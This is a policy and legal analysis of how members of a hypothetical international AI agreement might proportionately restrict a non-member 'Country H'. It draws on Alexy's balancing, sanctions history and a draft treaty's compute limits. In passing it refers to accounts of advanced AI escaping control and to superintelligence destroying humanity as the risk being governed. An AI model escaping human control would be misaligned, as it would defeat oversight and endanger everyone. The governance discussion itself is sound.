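Suppose a dangerous training run would kill all 8 billion people on Earth, and the monitored ban leaves a 0.1% yearly risk of such a run. The expected number of deaths is 8 billion × 0.001, or 8 million a year. By this arithmetic alone, members could justify killing all 5 million people in Country H to remove the risk, because this would save an expected 3 million more lives than it took in the first year. Nobody is proposing that, but reasoning that permits it will easily permit an embargo or a seizure.

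Even if the probability were one in a million, the expected loss would still be 8,000 lives a year. Nobody can measure a probability that small for something that has never happened, so Country H could never produce enough evidence to reduce the estimate to zero. Members who wanted a harsh measure would only have to name a probability that nobody could rule out.

A moderate restriction failed under the weight formula on similar facts because the formula's scale has a maximum of 4. The death of 8 billion people scores 4, and so, presumably, do the health risks of smoking, which Alexy uses as an example of a weighty reason. Someone who counts expected deaths can fairly object that a scale that rates these harms equally leaves out the most important fact in the case. Alexy designed the scale for disputes over rights within a state, where no one is threatening to kill everyone.

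But expected value also treats a 0.1% probability the same whether it comes from a thousand observed cases or from somebody's guess. Alexy's reliability factor is meant to capture this difference. If members had measured the 0.1%, reliability would be 1 and a moderate restriction would pass. The restriction fails in the first example because the evidence is poor, not because the probability is low.

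If members count only expected deaths, and only on one side, there is a strong case that balancing no longer constrains anything. There are several ways to avoid this, some better than others.

### Better evidence for heavier restrictions

Alexy adds to his formula a rule that the more heavily a restriction interferes with a right, the more certain its factual premises must be. Under this rule, members could take light measures against Country H on weak evidence, but they would need reliable evidence to seize its chips.

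The German Federal Constitutional Court (2010) considered how much evidence a warning of catastrophe needs. A German woman living in Zurich feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, would create tiny black holes that would grow and destroy the Earth, perhaps within five years. She wanted Germany to press CERN to limit the collider's energy.

The court said that the greater the possible harm to life, the lower the probability at which a state must act. Scientists must be able to rule out an apocalyptic outcome for practical purposes. This part of the ruling favours members who want to restrict Country H. But the court refused to hear her complaint because she had not explained how the experiment could destroy the Earth, and she had to do so however great the feared harm. It found her "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about"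 (quoted in The Independent, *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world*). The judges pointed out that without this requirement, anyone could stop any research project by inventing a warning to fit it.

This ruling is consistent with Alexy's rule, under which a greater harm lowers the probability needed to justify action, a heavier restriction requires better evidence, and a warning always needs a plausible causal account. The ruling is only indirect support because the woman wanted to force the state to act, and a state may be free to take precautions that no court would order. Country H would instead be asking whether others may act against it.

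The general warning about AI probably meets the court's standard, since specialists have described how an advanced system could escape control and debate those accounts in detail. Members would still have to explain how Country H's chips could produce such a system and what would stop other countries from containing it. If they could explain this only for a data centre a hundred times larger, they would have a reason to limit the growth of Country H's computing capacity but not to seize the chips it already has.

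A new kind of catastrophe has no earlier cases to study, so the evidence may stay weak until it is too late. That is a reason to allow light measures early, as the formula does, but the formula could still prevent members from taking a heavy measure that later proved necessary.

### The risks of the restriction itself

Expected deaths should include those that the restriction might cause. Reducing the yearly risk from 0.1% to 0.02% by seizing the chips would save an expected 6.4 million lives a year. A 1% chance of a war that killed 10 million people would add 100,000 expected deaths, which would barely change the result. But if Country H had a nuclear-armed ally, and seizure carried a 1% chance of a war that killed a billion people, it would add 10 million expected deaths, more than seizure would prevent in its first year.

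Its benefits would outweigh its risks by the end of the second year if the chips would otherwise have stayed equally dangerous. Counting the risk of war therefore doesn't always favour restraint, but it does mean that members can no longer justify a measure by the size of the danger alone, because both acting and not acting may lead to catastrophe.

The risk of concentrated power is harder to quantify. A group of states that could seize chips wherever it saw a danger would need forces and intelligence that no country could resist. A later government could use them for conquest, or to protect its own AI projects from competition. Permanent domination would also be an irreversible global harm, and the group's members can estimate its probability no better than that of an AI catastrophe. They should at least scrutinize both estimates equally.

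Reviewers can overlook smaller harms when the feared one is so large. Jung (2026) examines the case of a patient in South Korea with MERS, a viral respiratory disease, whose prolonged isolation suspended the cancer treatment keeping the patient alive. Jung argues that preventing transmission is different from denying treatment for an unrelated illness, and that suspending urgent treatment needs especially strong justification. If members shut down Country H's data centre, patients whose hospitals depend on it would be in a similar position. Members could avoid most of this harm by hosting the hospitals' software before the shutdown.

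### Measures that no estimate can justify

Members could also rule out some measures in advance. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights already forbids torture, even in an emergency that threatens the life of a nation. The measures ruled out against a holdout might include attacks on civilians and cutting off food or medicine.

Alexy doesn't treat such limits as absolute. He thinks some violations are so severe that hardly any reason could justify them, and that balancing itself produces this result. The difference between "hardly any reason" and "no reason" hardly matters at ordinary stakes, but it matters a great deal if someone claims to be saving 8 billion lives, because that might be reason enough.

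The legal scholar Ralf Poscher has suggested guaranteeing everyone a minimum position instead of balancing. Alexy objects that this would allow serious restrictions for trivial reasons, as long as the minimum remained. He is right if the minimum replaces balancing, but members could guarantee Country H food, medicine and working hospitals and still balance every restriction above that level.

A drawback of an absolute rule is that anyone who accepts it must keep to it even if breaking it really would save everyone. It is easier to defend as a rule for governments than as a claim about every imaginable case, because a government that wants to starve a rival can always produce a frightening estimate. If there were an exception for large enough numbers, any government willing to claim such a number could use it.

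### What the earlier stages still exclude

The severity of a feared harm doesn't excuse a measure that fails proportionality review before the balancing stage. In October 2009 the British Treasury barred the country's financial sector from dealing with Bank Mellat, a major Iranian commercial bank, because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. The judges accepted that nuclear proliferation was serious enough to justify a precautionary approach, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Supreme Court* (2013).

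In *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013), the UK Supreme Court set aside the Treasury's ban on Bank Mellat, by five votes to four on its substance. The majority reasoned that any bank might unknowingly help to finance weapons, and that Bank Mellat posed no greater risk than comparable banks the Treasury had left alone. They found that singling it out was arbitrary and out of proportion to anything the ban could achieve. The dissenting judges would have given the Treasury more leeway and thought it had good reasons for leaving out the other Iranian banks. The court also held, by six votes to three, that the Treasury should have given the bank notice and a chance to respond.

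Country H could make the same complaint if members restricted it but not a similar country with equally unguarded chips. However, members could answer the complaint by restricting both. The right to respond would help Country H more, because it could correct mistakes about its data centre before the restriction took effect.

The necessity test protects Country H more reliably. The embargo and the monitored ban both leave a yearly risk of 0.1%, so the embargo would save no more lives than the ban, even with 8 billion at stake. Members who cite the total danger as a reason for the embargo are counting lives that the monitored ban would save anyway.

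This protection depends on the two measures being equally effective. Suppose a new estimate put the embargo's risk at 0.0999%. The difference is only one in a million, but it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths a year, and a strict necessity test would no longer exclude the embargo. No one can estimate the risk from Country H that precisely, so members should treat such measures as equally effective, much as Canadian courts accept an alternative that achieves the aim in a real and substantial manner. They could ignore any difference smaller than the uncertainty in their estimates.

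Seizure is the hard case because, on the invented figures, it leaves much less risk than the monitored ban. If members had good evidence that Country H was about to train a model that could kill everyone, and no milder measure would stop it, they could probably justify seizure at every stage of the review. Country H's best defence would be to show that the evidence was weaker than members claimed or that seizure was likely to start a war.

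## How treaties have restricted trade with states outside them

Governments have tried several of the measures that members might consider for Country H. The Montreal Protocol and the nuclear export rules restricted trade with states that had stayed out of an agreement. The cases of Cuba in 1962 and Iraq in 1990 show how a very narrow restriction and a very broad one worked, though neither country was a holdout in that sense.

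| Case | What the target lost | Who bore most of the burden | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, from 1990 | Trade in ozone-depleting substances and some products containing them | Industries that made or used them | Joining, or showing compliance |
| Nuclear trade with India, until 2008 | Reactors, nuclear fuel and related equipment | India's nuclear power industry | An exception in return for partial inspections and other commitments |
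| Cuba, 1962 | Deliveries of offensive weapons | Soviet arms shipments | Removal of the missiles and bombers |
| Iraq, 1990–2003 | Nearly all trade | The whole population | The overthrow of the government |

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, in force since 1989, phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which shields life on Earth from ultraviolet radiation. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and electronics cleaning. They do the same damage wherever they enter the air, so a country outside the treaty could undo the members' cuts by making more.

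Members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to limit their trade with non-parties. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, publishes the current rules as *Article 4*. Members had to stop importing the main CFCs and halons (used in fire extinguishers) from non-parties in January 1990, and stop exporting these chemicals to them in January 1993. They later banned imports from non-parties of six kinds of product containing these chemicals, including refrigerators and car air conditioners. A state that joined the treaty but rejected a later amendment counted as a non-party, and so faced trade bans, only for the chemicals that amendment added.

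Members also agreed to discourage exports to non-parties of technology for making or using the chemicals, and to stop subsidising such exports. Paragraph 7 exempts equipment that helps to contain, recover, recycle or destroy the chemicals, or to develop alternatives. A member could therefore help a non-party buy a machine for recovering CFCs from old refrigerators. Withholding the machine would have burdened the non-party and harmed the ozone layer.

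The bans left food, medicine and most other trade alone, but they could be harsher than the limits on members. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) points out that a non-party lost its supply completely, while members phased theirs out. Developing countries that joined got ten extra years. According to the OECD, the bans were meant to encourage every country to join and to stop producers from moving to countries outside the treaty. Only the second purpose directly protects members from what outsiders do.

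Paragraph 8 made an exception for a non-party that followed the same rules as the parties. The non-party had to report the same data, and a meeting of the parties had to find that it fully complied with the limits. It also had to comply with Article 4 itself, which meant refusing to trade in the chemicals with other non-parties. The 1987 wording, in an earlier version of the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, exempted only the parties' imports from such a state. The parties later extended the exemption to their exports to it.

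UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/17B* exempted Colombia from the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions on non-parties, starting in January 1993 and lasting until it joined. In *Decision IV/17C*, the parties offered a provisional exemption from the export bans to any other non-party that declared its compliance and sent supporting data by 31 March 1993. *Decision V/3* then extended this exemption for Jordan, Malta, Poland and Turkey, which were still ratifying an amendment, provided that each sent another year's data. Victor's *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (1996) reports that the treaty's Implementation Committee had considered data from 22 states seeking exemption and accepted 13.

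A state could therefore escape the bans without joining, though the committee turned some applicants down. But Colombia and the four countries in the later decision were on their way to joining. The titles of later decisions, listed in UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Trade with non-parties in compliance with the Protocol*, name Belgium, Portugal, Kenya, Haiti and other states that had been slow to ratify one amendment. The exemption worked well for latecomers, but nobody knows whether members would have renewed it year after year for a state that complied but had decided never to join.

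The Montreal Protocol's bans on trade with non-members probably persuaded some states to join. South Korea was making a growing share of its own ozone-depleting substances and could probably have become self-sufficient. But it exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, and the treaty allowed for a future ban on goods made with CFCs, even if they contained none. South Korea joined in 1992. A year later, members decided that such a ban wasn't feasible.

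India and China refused to join until they received money. Members created a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs, with $160 million for 1991–93 and another $80 million to cover the accession of India and China. The OECD concluded that nobody could separate the effect of the bans from that of the fund. Each new member left those still outside with fewer countries to trade with, so the bans cost them more. By 1997 only 24 countries, with about 120 million people in total, remained outside. Most of these countries were newly formed or at war.

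According to the WTO's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol*, every country had joined by 2009, so the bans on trade with non-parties had little remaining effect. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended the bans to hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs but warm the climate. By July 2026, 173 of the 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). The ban on trading these gases with countries that have not ratified it starts only in 2033, so those countries have had many years' warning.

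### Nuclear trade and India

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), an informal association that sets common rules for nuclear exports. Since 1992 its members have generally sold reactors and fuel only to states that place all their nuclear activities under safeguards, the inspection and accounting arrangements of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states are exempt.

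In principle, a state could meet this condition without joining the treaty. India couldn't meet it and keep its weapons programme, so in practice the NSG asked for the main thing the treaty would have required. India could still buy oil, grain and airliners abroad, but by 2008 its power reactors were running well below capacity for lack of uranium.

In September 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the 45 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) agreed to make an exception for India, which stayed outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons. India promised to separate its civilian and military plants and to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards by 2014. It also promised to continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing, to follow the NSG's export rules, and not to spread the technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium.

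Supporters of the exception could argue that the old condition had stopped doing any good. India had built weapons despite it and wasn't going to give them up, so refusing to sell India fuel mainly reduced its electricity supply. The exception let inspectors into reactors they had never been allowed to enter and kept imported uranium in those reactors. India also had a fairly good record of not passing weapons technology to others, which was the danger that export rules could still reduce.

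Critics reply that imported uranium can free domestic uranium for weapons. Suppose a country mines 300 tonnes a year and its power stations use all of it. If it imports 300 tonnes for the power stations, it can put everything it mines into weapons, even though inspectors account for every imported gram. Eight of India's power reactors also stayed outside safeguards. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that India's arsenal grew from perhaps 60 or 70 warheads in 2008 to about 180 in early 2025. China and Pakistan were enlarging their arsenals too, so the imports may not have caused the growth.

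The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) exception for India was unfair to states that had given up nuclear weapons in return for peaceful nuclear trade, since India got the trade and kept its weapons. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and didn't get it. Its record was much worse than India's, because the head of its enrichment programme, A. Q. Khan, had sold weapons technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. But the NSG had exempted one named country instead of publishing conditions that any outsider could try to meet, so Pakistan could say that India's importance to Washington had decided the matter.

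Asking India for safeguards and export controls instead of treaty membership was sensible, because these dealt with actual dangers, but the terms were too generous. India didn't have to stop making material for bombs, and if it tests another bomb, the NSG's statement provides only for consultations. American law is stricter and would generally require the United States to end its own nuclear trade with India.

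### The naval quarantine of Cuba

The American quarantine of Cuba was narrower still. Kennedy's proclamation of 23 October 1962 listed surface-to-surface missiles, bombers, bombs, warheads and the equipment to support them. On 25 October the navy let the Soviet tanker *Bucharest* and an East German passenger ship pass because neither was carrying anything on the list. The next day sailors boarded the *Marucla*, a Lebanese-registered freighter under Soviet charter, found no weapons and let it continue.

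The proclamation allowed force only in self-defence or if a ship refused to comply, and then only as much as was necessary. Even so, on 27 October American destroyers dropped small explosive charges to make a Soviet submarine surface. They didn't know it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its captain wanted to use the torpedo and another officer talked him out of it.

The quarantine lasted four weeks. Kennedy ended it on 20 November, after the Soviet Union had withdrawn its missiles and agreed to withdraw its bombers. In return, he had conditionally promised not to invade Cuba and secretly assured the Soviet Union that American missiles would leave Turkey. The navy had prevented more weapons from arriving, but removing those already on the island required an agreement.

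The United States had also imposed a general trade embargo on Cuba in February 1962, which outlasted the quarantine by decades. The embargo was meant to weaken or change a government, and it had no end point as easy to observe as the quarantine's, which was the removal of the missiles.

### The embargo on Iraq

The UN Security Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq on 6 August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Resolution 661 exempted medical supplies and, "in humanitarian circumstances", food. But Iraq imported most of its food and paid for it by selling oil. The resolution also banned oil sales, so Iraq lost the income it needed to buy the exempted food and medicine.

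The Council offered in 1991 to let Iraq sell some oil to buy food and medicine. Iraq's government rejected the terms and did not accept a later version until 1996, so the first food under the programme arrived in March 1997. The government therefore shares the blame for the hardship of those years. Any embargo meant to work through a population's suffering has this weakness, because a ruler who doesn't mind the suffering can wait, or even use it as propaganda.

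The number of deaths is still disputed. In 1999 UNICEF, the UN children's agency, reported from a survey of central and southern Iraq that deaths before the age of five had risen from 56 per 1,000 births in the late 1980s to 131 in the late 1990s. UNICEF calculated that half a million fewer children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if the earlier decline in mortality had continued. A rough calculation gives a similar figure, since about 90 extra deaths per 1,000 births, with 700,000 births a year, comes to 504,000 over eight years.

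Later surveys didn't find this rise. In 2004, 2006 and 2011, after the government had fallen, interviewers asked Iraqi women about all their children's births and deaths, including those in the 1990s. Their answers implied child mortality of about 40 per 1,000 throughout the decade. The demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli reviewed this evidence in 2017 and concluded that Iraq's government, whose staff had carried out the 1999 fieldwork, had rigged the results.

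The figure of half a million should therefore be dropped, but the embargo may still have caused deaths. Child mortality had been falling before 1990 and then stopped falling. If it would otherwise have averaged 30 per 1,000 instead of 40, there would have been 56,000 extra child deaths over eight years. Some of those would have been due to the 1991 war, which wrecked power stations and water treatment plants that the embargo then made harder to repair.

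### Deaths across many countries

Researchers can't separate the effects of sanctions from those of war and bad government by studying one country's history. *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot, 2025) therefore compares death rates by age across 152 countries from 1971 to 2021. Its methods include giving more weight to unsanctioned countries that resembled the sanctioned ones and checking whether mortality was already rising before sanctions began.

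By one estimate, sanctions cause about 564,000 deaths a year (95% confidence interval roughly 368,000 to 761,000). That is comparable to the toll of armed conflict over the same period, according to CEPR's *Sanctions Are as Deadly as Armed Conflicts*. *New Study Estimates Over Half a Million People Die Each Year* reports that children under five made up 51% of the deaths and that the effect generally grew the longer sanctions lasted.

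The effects were strongest for economic sanctions and for those imposed by single governments, especially the United States. The study found no clear effect for UN sanctions. UN measures have mostly been narrower since the mid-1990s, which would explain this. But there have also been fewer of them, and small effects are hard to detect in a small group.

The main limitation is that governments don't impose sanctions at random. They usually impose them in response to a coup, a war or a crackdown, which can itself raise mortality, and no statistical method fully removes that problem. CEPR, the institute where two of the three researchers work, also campaigns against broad American sanctions, which is a reason to check the results but not to dismiss them. *Beyond national resilience* (Sajadi, Moradi-Lakeh and colleagues, 2025) found the evidence compelling, but it is a short published letter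 that didn't test the data again.

The exact total matters less for Country H than the pattern. The evidence from Iraq alone gave weak support to the claim that broad embargoes kill children, because the best-known part of it was false. The new study supports that claim with data from many countries. It provides much less evidence about the effects of banning one category of goods that makes up only a small part of a country's trade.

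### Targeted sanctions and resolution 2664

The embargo on Iraq discredited general embargoes even before its reported death toll was corrected. Two successive heads of the UN's humanitarian programme there, Denis Halliday and Hans von Sponeck, resigned in protest. Since the mid-1990s the Security Council has preferred targeted sanctions, such as arms embargoes, travel bans and freezes on the assets of named people and companies.

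Targeted sanctions have a modest record. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of scholars, judged that they had changed the target's behaviour in about a tenth of the episodes it studied and had effectively limited what the target could do in a little over a quarter. Members who only want to prevent a dangerous training run need to limit what Country H can do, which seems easier than persuading it to join.

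Targeted sanctions can still obstruct aid. An asset freeze forbids anyone to provide money or goods, even indirectly, to a person on the sanctions list. If that person controls a port, an aid agency that pays the port's fees may be breaking the law, and its bank may refuse to make the payment as a precaution. For years aid agencies had to rely on exemptions that differed from one set of sanctions to the next.

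In December 2022 the Security Council adopted resolution 2664 by fourteen votes to none, with India abstaining. It exempts payments, goods and services necessary for humanitarian aid or basic human needs from asset freezes under all UN sanctions. Aid agencies don't need prior approval, though they should make reasonable efforts to keep people under sanctions from benefiting. The Council initially limited the exemption to two years for sanctions against Islamic State and al-Qaeda, then made it permanent in 2024.

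The resolution doesn't cover bans on trade in particular goods, or sanctions that governments impose on their own. But members could borrow its approach for Country H by exempting hospital computing in the text of the restriction, so that hospitals wouldn't need a committee's permission each time a machine broke down.

### What made narrow restrictions workable

To enforce a trade ban, customs officers must be able to recognise the banned goods. CFCs come in cylinders, and a laboratory can identify them. Goods made using CFCs are harder to identify, because a circuit board cleaned with a CFC solvent may carry no trace of it. The Montreal Protocol's technical panel advised that detection would cost far more than it was worth, and in UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision V/17* members accepted that banning such goods wasn't feasible. AI chips can be counted like cylinders, but inspecting a model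 reveals little about which chips were used to train it.

Even recognisable goods can be smuggled if some trade in them remains legal. Traders passed off new CFCs as recycled ones, which members could still sell, and the OECD cites an estimate of 20,000 tonnes of illegal trade a year. Iraq had the opposite problem, as the committee that reviewed its purchases held up many civilian orders because the goods also had military uses. Chlorine, for example, purifies water but is also a chemical weapon. The Security Council reversed the rule in May 2002, twelve years into the embargo and less than a year before the American invasion. Iraq could then import any civilian goods except those on a published list, which needed review.

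Narrow bans are also easier to accept when the target can meet its needs in another way. In 1987 American industry insisted that it had no economic alternative to CFCs. Companies then found substitutes faster and more cheaply than they had predicted, and some, such as new ways to clean electronics, saved money. The fund paid for many poorer countries to switch. The Soviet Union had justified its missiles in Cuba as protection against an invasion, and Kennedy's promise not to invade addressed that need. Iraq had no substitute for its oil income. Country H's substitute would be the hosted computing in the monitored ban.

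Finally, somebody other than the target has to be able to check whether it complies. The Montreal Protocol was weak in this respect. According to Victor, the committee had the power to check whether the figures that countries reported were true, but by 1995 it had never tried to. Atmospheric measurements provided a check that no government could refuse. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of the chemical CFC-11 had been rising although countries reported almost no production, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. China was a member, so joining did not guarantee compliance. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, notes that reviews prompted by these emissions found a range of weaknesses in the treaty's institutions (EIA, 2025).

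CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, lets its members accept a non-party's permits if they are comparable to the members' own. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (de Anzizu, 2023) describes how wildlife traders used non-parties to make illegal goods look legal. Members closed this loophole, without requiring non-parties to join, by accepting such permits only from states that had told the treaty's secretariat which authorities and scientific institutions were responsible for them.

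A check doesn't always need the target's consent. Fidel Castro refused to let UN inspectors into Cuba, so American aircraft photographed the empty launch sites. Soviet crews also uncovered the missiles on their ships' decks to show that they were leaving. Members would learn less about Country H this way, because a data centre looks the same from the air whatever it is computing.

Those who impose a restriction must also be willing to lift it when a check shows compliance. In 1991 the UN Security Council promised to lift its ban on Iraqi exports, including oil, once Iraq had disarmed under UN inspection. But in 1997 the American Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that compliance on weapons should be enough to end the sanctions, which gave Iraq's government less reason to cooperate. The inspectors left in December 1998. After the 2003 invasion, American-led investigators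 concluded that Iraq had destroyed its hidden chemical weapons in 1991, twelve years before the embargo ended.

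## Proposed restrictions on states outside an AI agreement

No treaty of this kind exists for AI, so proposals are the only guide to how one might treat Country H. The most detailed is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 and have since revised. Under Article I, only members may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence without supervision. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

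An Executive Council would run the agreement, and a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version from If Anyone Builds It, gave every member a vote in a general conference and had a council of 15 states. In the latest text, the council starts with only the United States and China, and either can veto the technical body's decisions. Country H would therefore face rules controlled by the two countries furthest ahead in AI.

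### The limits on chips and training

Members would have to keep every cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s in a declared facility, where inspectors could monitor it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the computing cluster of a well-funded university lab.

The draft also limits how many operations a developer may use to train a model. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the three thresholds, one of which applies to post-training (further training of an existing model). The last column below assumes, as before, that each of Country H's 2,000 chips sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

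| Operations | Rule for members above this number | Time Country H would need to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Training needs approval and monitoring | 3.5 hours |
| 10²³ | No post-training of older models | 35 hours |
| 10²⁴ | No training | 2 weeks |

Scher and colleagues assume faster, less precise arithmetic, which would cut the two weeks to about six days. On the same assumption, 16 chips would take a week to reach the first threshold and two years to reach the last. The researchers call all these numbers their best guesses.

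Country H's data centre is 125 times larger than the cluster limit, which makes the limit look more extreme than it is. If members only wanted a prohibited training run to take at least a year, so that they had time to notice it, they could leave clusters of up to 79 chips unmonitored, assuming the speed used in the table. Country H's data centre would still be 25 times that limit.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used a data centre of this size to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. It had 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had slowed down to satisfy American export rules. The run took about two months and roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and V3 was then among the best models anyone could download. DeepSeek had a skilled research team, which Country H lacks, but members couldn't dismiss Country H's chips as too few to matter.

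Nobody knows how large a dangerous training run would be. If it took 10²⁷ operations, Country H would need 40 years.

### What members would assume about a large training run

Under Article II, members would assume that AI development aims at superintelligence if it exceeds the training limits and the technical body hasn't authorised it. Owning chips doesn't trigger this assumption. Country H trains nothing, so the assumption doesn't apply to it yet.

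Article XII is less clear. It lets members act against a non-party whose activities aim at superintelligence "in violation of" several articles, including the one on clusters. That article binds only members, so a non-party can't violate it. But a government that wanted to act against Country H could argue that an unmonitored data centre was enough evidence that H was aiming at superintelligence. The drafters could prevent this by adding that possessing such a data centre does not, by itself, prove anything about a country's aims.

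If Country H spent three weeks training its own medical translation model, using 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, members would have to treat this as an attempt to build superintelligence. DeepSeek used about twice as many operations to train V3 without causing any destruction. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit below the level at which they expected danger from 2025 methods, to leave a margin for better methods. By their own account, a run slightly above the limit would probably be harmless. A member could ask the technical body for an exception, since Article IV mentions medical technology, but Country H apparently couldn't, because Article I reserves such supervised activities for members.

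Without the assumption, members would have to prove what a government intended, and it could finish training before they succeeded. But they could instead use the limit as a trigger for investigation. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends thresholds for this purpose, to identify models that may be risky and need further scrutiny. Members could ask Country H to pause the run and explain it, and give it the five days that the draft gives an accused member. A pause would do Country H little harm. If it refused to pause, members would have evidence about this particular run, which they don't get from its refusal to join.

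### Chips and the machines that make them

Under Article VI, members would by default refuse to sell non-parties AI chips or the equipment to make them. Members would also need authorisation to sell other advanced chips to non-parties.

The equipment ban addresses the more lasting danger, because AI chips typically have a useful life of a few years, while a chip factory can keep producing new ones. The ban would place almost no burden on Country H, which has no chip industry and no prospect of one. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, so members could enforce the ban without searching every cargo.

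The ban on AI chips would slowly shut down Country H's data centre. If a fifth of its chips failed or became obsolete each year, it would have about 1,000 left after three years and 650 after five. Hospitals would lose the service even though members hadn't removed any chips.

A narrower rule would let Country H hand over a broken chip and buy one of equal capacity, so that its total never exceeded 2,000 H100-equivalents. The draft already requires members to treat broken chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction, and the same certificates would work here. This rule would prevent Country H's stock of chips from growing as effectively as a full ban would. It wouldn't make the existing data centre any safer, so members who considered 2,000 chips too many would need another measure.

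The rule on other advanced chips is by far the broadest. "Advanced" means made with the 28-nanometre process, introduced around 2011, or a finer one, so the rule covers processors in ordinary phones, cars and hospital equipment. Members have a reason to watch this trade because some of these chips could be repurposed for AI. But if officials had to authorise every shipment, clinics could wait months for a scanner. Members could instead exempt finished consumer and medical devices and require authorisation only for bulk orders of chips suitable for building a large cluster.

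### AI services, researchers and visas

In a post about states outside the agreement, MIRI also proposes a ban on importing AI services developed in those states. MIRI argues on economic grounds that companies there could undercut members' companies by spending less on safety. Suppose clinics in a neighbouring member state use Country H's translation service. Under an import ban, the clinics would lose their translator, and Country H would lose its customers and be left with idle chips that it could use for training.

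An import ban could still address a danger if foreign sales paid for prohibited training, or if the service ran on a model more capable than members allow. In that case, members could ban only services built on models trained above the limits. Country H could name the downloaded model it uses, and a buyer could compare the service's answers with those of the public version. This check wouldn't catch every deception, but the broader import ban would burden even honest companies that nobody suspected.

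Article VIII forbids members to assist prohibited research anywhere, including by funding, teaching or publishing it. The danger is that a few experts could give a country the skills it lacks. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. MIRI wants researchers who violate the ban to risk arrest even if they move to a country outside the agreement.

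This rule restricts members' own people more than it restricts Country H, and it doesn't cover other research. A doctor from a member state could still help Country H's hospitals build a diagnostic tool. A computer science lecturer would have more difficulty, because the same course on training methods could help a student improve a hospital's software or build a dangerous model. The technical body would define what is prohibited and could change the definition. If lecturers risk prison, members should at least publish the list of prohibited topics, as far as they can without teaching the methods, and give people time to adjust when it changes.

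Article XII treats visa bans, sanctions and asset restrictions as steps members would normally take before using force against a superintelligence project. But in explaining the article, Scher and colleagues also describe sanctions and visa bans as incentives for countries that hesitate to join. Country H has no such project, so it could face a visa ban under their explanation but not under the article itself. An agreement should state whether members may impose these measures on a country only because it has not joined.

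A ban on all of Country H's citizens might also make members less safe. Article X offers asylum to people who report secret AI projects, and MIRI wants to fund safer work for former AI developers. The ban would keep out engineers from Country H who wanted to report a project or take up such work. Members could instead ban only people they had evidence against, and exempt anyone who came to report a violation.

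### Sabotage and force

If other measures failed, or in an emergency, Article XII would let a member sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy them by military action. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) therefore describes the members as a "defensive military coalition". Any member with credible evidence could act, subject to review by the Executive Council, and the others would agree not to retaliate.

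The measures must be necessary and proportionate, and members may not use them to annex territory or change a government. They must limit harm to civilians and essential services, but only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". In Country H, the hospitals' computing is in the same building as the target. An attack that disabled only the fast connections between chips could stop a training run and leave much of the hospitals' computing intact. Members should have to rule out that option before bombing the building.

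The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Many international lawyers would extend this right to an attack that is about to happen. Extending it to a training run that might produce a system that might later kill people is much harder. Even if members agreed not to object to one another's strikes on Country H, their agreement wouldn't make the strikes lawful, because the Charter prohibits force against any state and prevails over other treaties.

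In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. They argue that states already have the means and a strong motive to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world through AI. A government would expect others to disrupt its project, so it wouldn't start it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. States would begin with spying and covert sabotage and could then attack power supplies or data centres.

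One attraction for an outsider is that nobody punishes it for staying outside. Country H could keep its trade, visas and chips as long as it didn't start a threatening project. Sabotage can also be narrowly targeted. Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly built by the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant around 2010. It also infected many thousands of computers elsewhere, but did little harm to most of them because its designers aimed it at one type of installation.

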